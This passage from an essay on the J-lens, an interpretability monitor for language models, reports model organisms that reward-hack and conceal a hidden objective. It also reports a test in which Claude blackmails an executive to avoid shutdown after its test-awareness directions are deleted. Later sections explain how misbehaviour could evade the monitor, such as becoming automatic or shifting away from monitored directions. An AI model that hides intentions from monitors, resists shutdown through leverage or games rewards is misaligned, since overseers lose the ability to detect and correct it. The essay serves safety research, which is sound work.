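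The result is harder to interpret because the words were already common after the fine-tuning on documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training only partly reduced them. The J-lens may have detected a bad disposition very early, or it may have detected only that the model had recently been trained on many documents about trickery. The words didn't appear at any stage on requests unrelated to code, which fits both explanations because the model's misbehavior and the documents both involved code. Training a model on documents that describe the same cheats but condemn them would help distinguish the two explanations.

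The signal was also strongest after the forced "I" and weaker over the first 20 tokens the model generated freely. A monitor of ordinary traffic would have only freely generated tokens to work with, unless it reran each request with the "I" forced.

The other model organism had learned that reward models, which grade answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed this. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in the J-lens, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a baseline without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not show either word in the misaligned model.

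The contrast with the baseline is clear, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew to look for "reward" and "bias". Most of the other words in the list were harmless, such as "assistant" and "bot". Teams of auditors had earlier tried to discover this model's objective without being told what it was. Repeating that exercise with the J-lens as the only tool would show whether "reward" and "bias" are enough to lead auditors toward the objective.

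### The blackmail test

An intervention can show whether the words in the J-lens affect what a model does. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the text, which suggests the model recognised that the situation was staged.

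Gurnee and colleagues deleted the J-lens directions for 28 words and fragments of this kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", at every token position in the workspace layers. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Intact model | Directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

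The increase in blackmail is unlikely to be due to chance. If deleting the directions had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 blackmail attempts would occur in the deletion runs only about once in 10,000 repetitions of the experiment. In most of the other deletion runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

It is harder to say what the deletion removed. A J-lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to say a word, so deleting the directions for "scenario" and "testing" makes it harder for the model to write that it is in a test scenario. Part of the fall from 71% to 3% therefore follows from the method itself. The change in wording could also explain some of the blackmail. The model reasoned in writing before it acted, and without a sentence such as "this is clearly a test" to influence what it wrote next, its reasoning might have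 gone differently even if it still silently recognised the test. Researchers could separate silent recognition from changed wording by deleting the directions only while the model reads the emails and restoring them before it starts to write.

Some of the deleted words are not specific to tests. In the Opus 4.6 audit, "fake" accompanied the model's own dishonesty, so deleting "fake" and "sham" might weaken a model's internal signal that it is about to do something wrong. General disruption could also explain the result, because Gurnee and colleagues compare the edited model with the intact one and not with a model that has lost 28 unrelated words.

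The experiment is still good evidence that these directions affect the model's decision, and that developers shouldn't take good behaviour in an obviously artificial test at face value. It is weaker evidence that a monitor could use the directions to read the model's beliefs about its situation.

### Turning words into a score

To run automatically, a monitor needs a number and a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score for test awareness from two words and 100 unrelated ones, such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged it over the workspace layers:

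score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of the unrelated words

With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the lens rates the two words about 2.7 times as likely as the unrelated ones, and a score of 3 means about 20 times.

The researchers compared the J-lens score with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that takes more compute and describes an activation in sentences. The NLA is trained to write descriptions from which the original activation can be rebuilt. Of about 94,000 points where Opus 4.6 was about to begin a turn, the NLA method flagged 198 (0.2%) as showing unstated awareness of being tested. The J-lens score separated those 198 from a sample of 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853. This measures agreement between two tools that read activations, and both could be wrong in the same places.

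The score did respond to changes that should affect it. In all six sets of tasks, it rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating a situation as a test and fell when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell in all eleven sets, significantly in eight.

The score was much worse at distinguishing tests from real use. Of 16 evaluations, 12 had a higher average score than coding sessions inside Anthropic, and only ten had a higher average than internal conversations. The word "fictional" can also rank high for innocent reasons. In Sonnet 4.5, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the J-lens when the model was playing a character at a user's request. Gurnee and colleagues present the score as a proof of concept and suggest using more words and having a language model filter out such cases.

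### An automated auditor

A language model can also read the words and interpret them. Gurnee and colleagues gave an Opus 4.6 investigator six transcripts and 18 claims about what the audited model had been thinking. For each claim, the investigator could inspect activations at any token, using the J-lens, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. Another model graded its answers from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the evidence it cited.

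With the J-lens, the investigator did about as well as with the NLA in four of the six cases, including one in which the audited model corrected a faulty calculator without saying so. Overall, it did modestly better with the J-lens than with the sparse autoencoder. This is a good result for a method that needs so little compute, especially as the investigator saw only the top 25 words from a single layer.

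In the other two cases the J-lens did much worse. In one transcript, a model learns that it earns a reward for even numbers, then is asked for a random odd number and answers 42. The J-lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", three related words that can't express a thought such as "I gave the wrong answer to get the reward". The investigator considered them weak evidence that the model suspected a test. The J-lens scored 4.5, compared with 10.0 for the NLA.

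In the other transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replies in Russian. According to the NLA's output, the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian words at that point, and the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. But the benchmark's correct answers come from an earlier study that used NLAs, so a tool whose output differs from an NLA's loses points even if the NLA is wrong. NLAs can produce fluent descriptions that don't match the activations, so the J-lens output might be correct.

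The task was also easier than monitoring, because the investigator received specific claims to check. A monitor has to detect problems without being told what to look for.

Neel Nanda's assessment in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues fits these results well. He expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, and wants to use it when auditing Google's Gemini models. He also expects many false positives, doesn't expect it to flag everything important, and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation. He thinks almost no existing interpretability method meets a higher standard. An auditor who finds "manipulation" in a readout therefore has a reason to look more closely, but still needs other evidence that the model was manipulating anyone.

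### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

False positives matter much more in monitoring than in audits. An auditor typically studies a transcript that is already suspicious, while a monitor has to check every transcript, and nearly all of them are harmless.

With invented figures, suppose that 100 of a million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones:

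| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless transcripts.

Common measures of a monitor's quality don't reveal this problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. The hypothetical monitor would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 out of 1. This score is a sensible way to compare monitors because a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. But it doesn't account for how rare misbehaviour is, so a developer can't use it alone to work out what share of flags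 will be correct.

The invented monitor is also far better than the test-awareness score. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% with 1% false alarms requires an AUROC of about 0.995. A monitor with the test-awareness score's AUROC of 0.853 would catch only about 20% at the same false alarm rate. On the 94,000 points in the Opus 4.6 transcripts, it would correctly flag about 40 of the 198 and wrongly flag about 940 others.

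Long transcripts make false alarms more likely, because a J-lens monitor takes a reading at every token. If each token of a harmless transcript independently has a 0.01% chance of triggering an alarm, a 10,000-token transcript has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of triggering at least one. Requiring related words to appear at several neighbouring tokens or layers would reduce the chance of a false alarm.

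A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates is run on the 10,089 flagged transcripts. It would flag 81 of the 90 bad ones and about 100 of the harmless ones, so about 45% of the remaining flags would be right. Reading the same activations with a slightly different list of words wouldn't help as much, because both monitors would wrongly flag a story about a forger. A check of what the model did to the files would be closer to independent. The J-lens could be valuable as a first filter in such a system, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no extra training.

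### Behaviour that may bypass the J-space

No threshold helps if the misbehaviour never appears in the readings. Gurnee and colleagues say they aren't comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. They worry most about practised behaviour. A model can do automatic tasks, such as breaking lines at the right width, without the J-space, and training might make harmful behaviour just as automatic.

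A simple model shows how this could happen. Let t be 1 when a coding task has tests that are easy to cheat, and let c be the strength of the concept "cheat" in the J-space. The model edits the tests when

w₁c + w₂t ≥ 1

At first w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the model cheats only if "cheat" is active, and a J-lens monitor can detect this. Every time cheating earns a reward, training can also strengthen the direct route from t, which raises w₂. Once w₂ reaches 1, the model edits the tests as before even when c is 0, and the monitor has nothing to detect.

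The reward-hacking model organism gives some evidence against this worry. It cheated on a large share of its tasks during reinforcement learning, yet deception words became more common in its J-lens. Practice on that scale evidently doesn't always make misbehaviour invisible. But the researchers counted these words at the start of answers to ordinary requests, not while the model was cheating, so they didn't directly test whether the cheating had become automatic.

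The J-lens can also miss a plan whose central idea has no single-token name. This may be why Kawada and Kellis found that a model's decision to trust a calculator lay outside the J-space. Even when the J-lens shows all the relevant words, it doesn't show how they relate, so "user", "secret" and "protect" could belong to a plan to guard the user's secret or to keep a secret from the user.

A model's architecture may also limit coverage. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A standard J-lens worked poorly on the looped model Ouro, so Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to each loop. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's written reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than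 that of earlier models. If Astra is looped, a standard J-lens might work worst on the kind of model where internal monitoring is most needed.

### Readings that change with training

Even ordinary training changes what a J-lens reading means. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model on a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and reported that the pain was gone. As the models processed the message, the J-lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished model, and "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. Both models can recognise the danger, but the base model tends to represent such reactions only once it starts answering.

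Other signals appeared almost exclusively in the finished model. When the researchers forced it to choose its less preferred option, such as cheap food over animal welfare, "BUT" rose sharply in the J-lens. The model then argued for the forced choice in 88% of cases, so a monitor that read only its answers would have missed the conflict, as would one with thresholds set on the base model. Thresholds and word lists therefore need retesting after each round of training.

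Training becomes a more serious problem if developers penalise a model for setting off the monitor. For example, if they penalise it whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Someone who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened.

A penalty on activations could have the same effect. Suppose a model represents an intention to cheat as (1, 0), later layers act on the sum of the two numbers, and the monitor reads only the first. Training can avoid the penalty by removing the intention, which gives (0, 0), or by moving it to the second number, which gives (0, 1). The monitor reads 0 either way, but if cheating still earns a reward, moving the intention scores better.

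Developers can recompute the J-lens from the new weights, which gives it an advantage over a fixed probe. The new lens would detect the moved intention if the second number still made the model more likely to talk about cheating in other contexts. It would miss the intention if training had also weakened that connection. A safer policy is to keep the readings out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

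Penalizing written reasoning doesn't always make it much harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded written reasoning during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

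Developers may also be able to make reasoning easier to monitor without training against a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a further stage of training that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model gives safe and unsafe answers equally often, the uncertainty about which it will give is 1 bit. If its reasoning always reveals which answer will follow, that uncertainty is removed, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning reads the same before both kinds of answer, the mutual information is 0.

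Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the extra training helped both probes and text monitors predict unsafe answers. So although the reward applies to text, it may also make a model's intentions easier to read from its activations.
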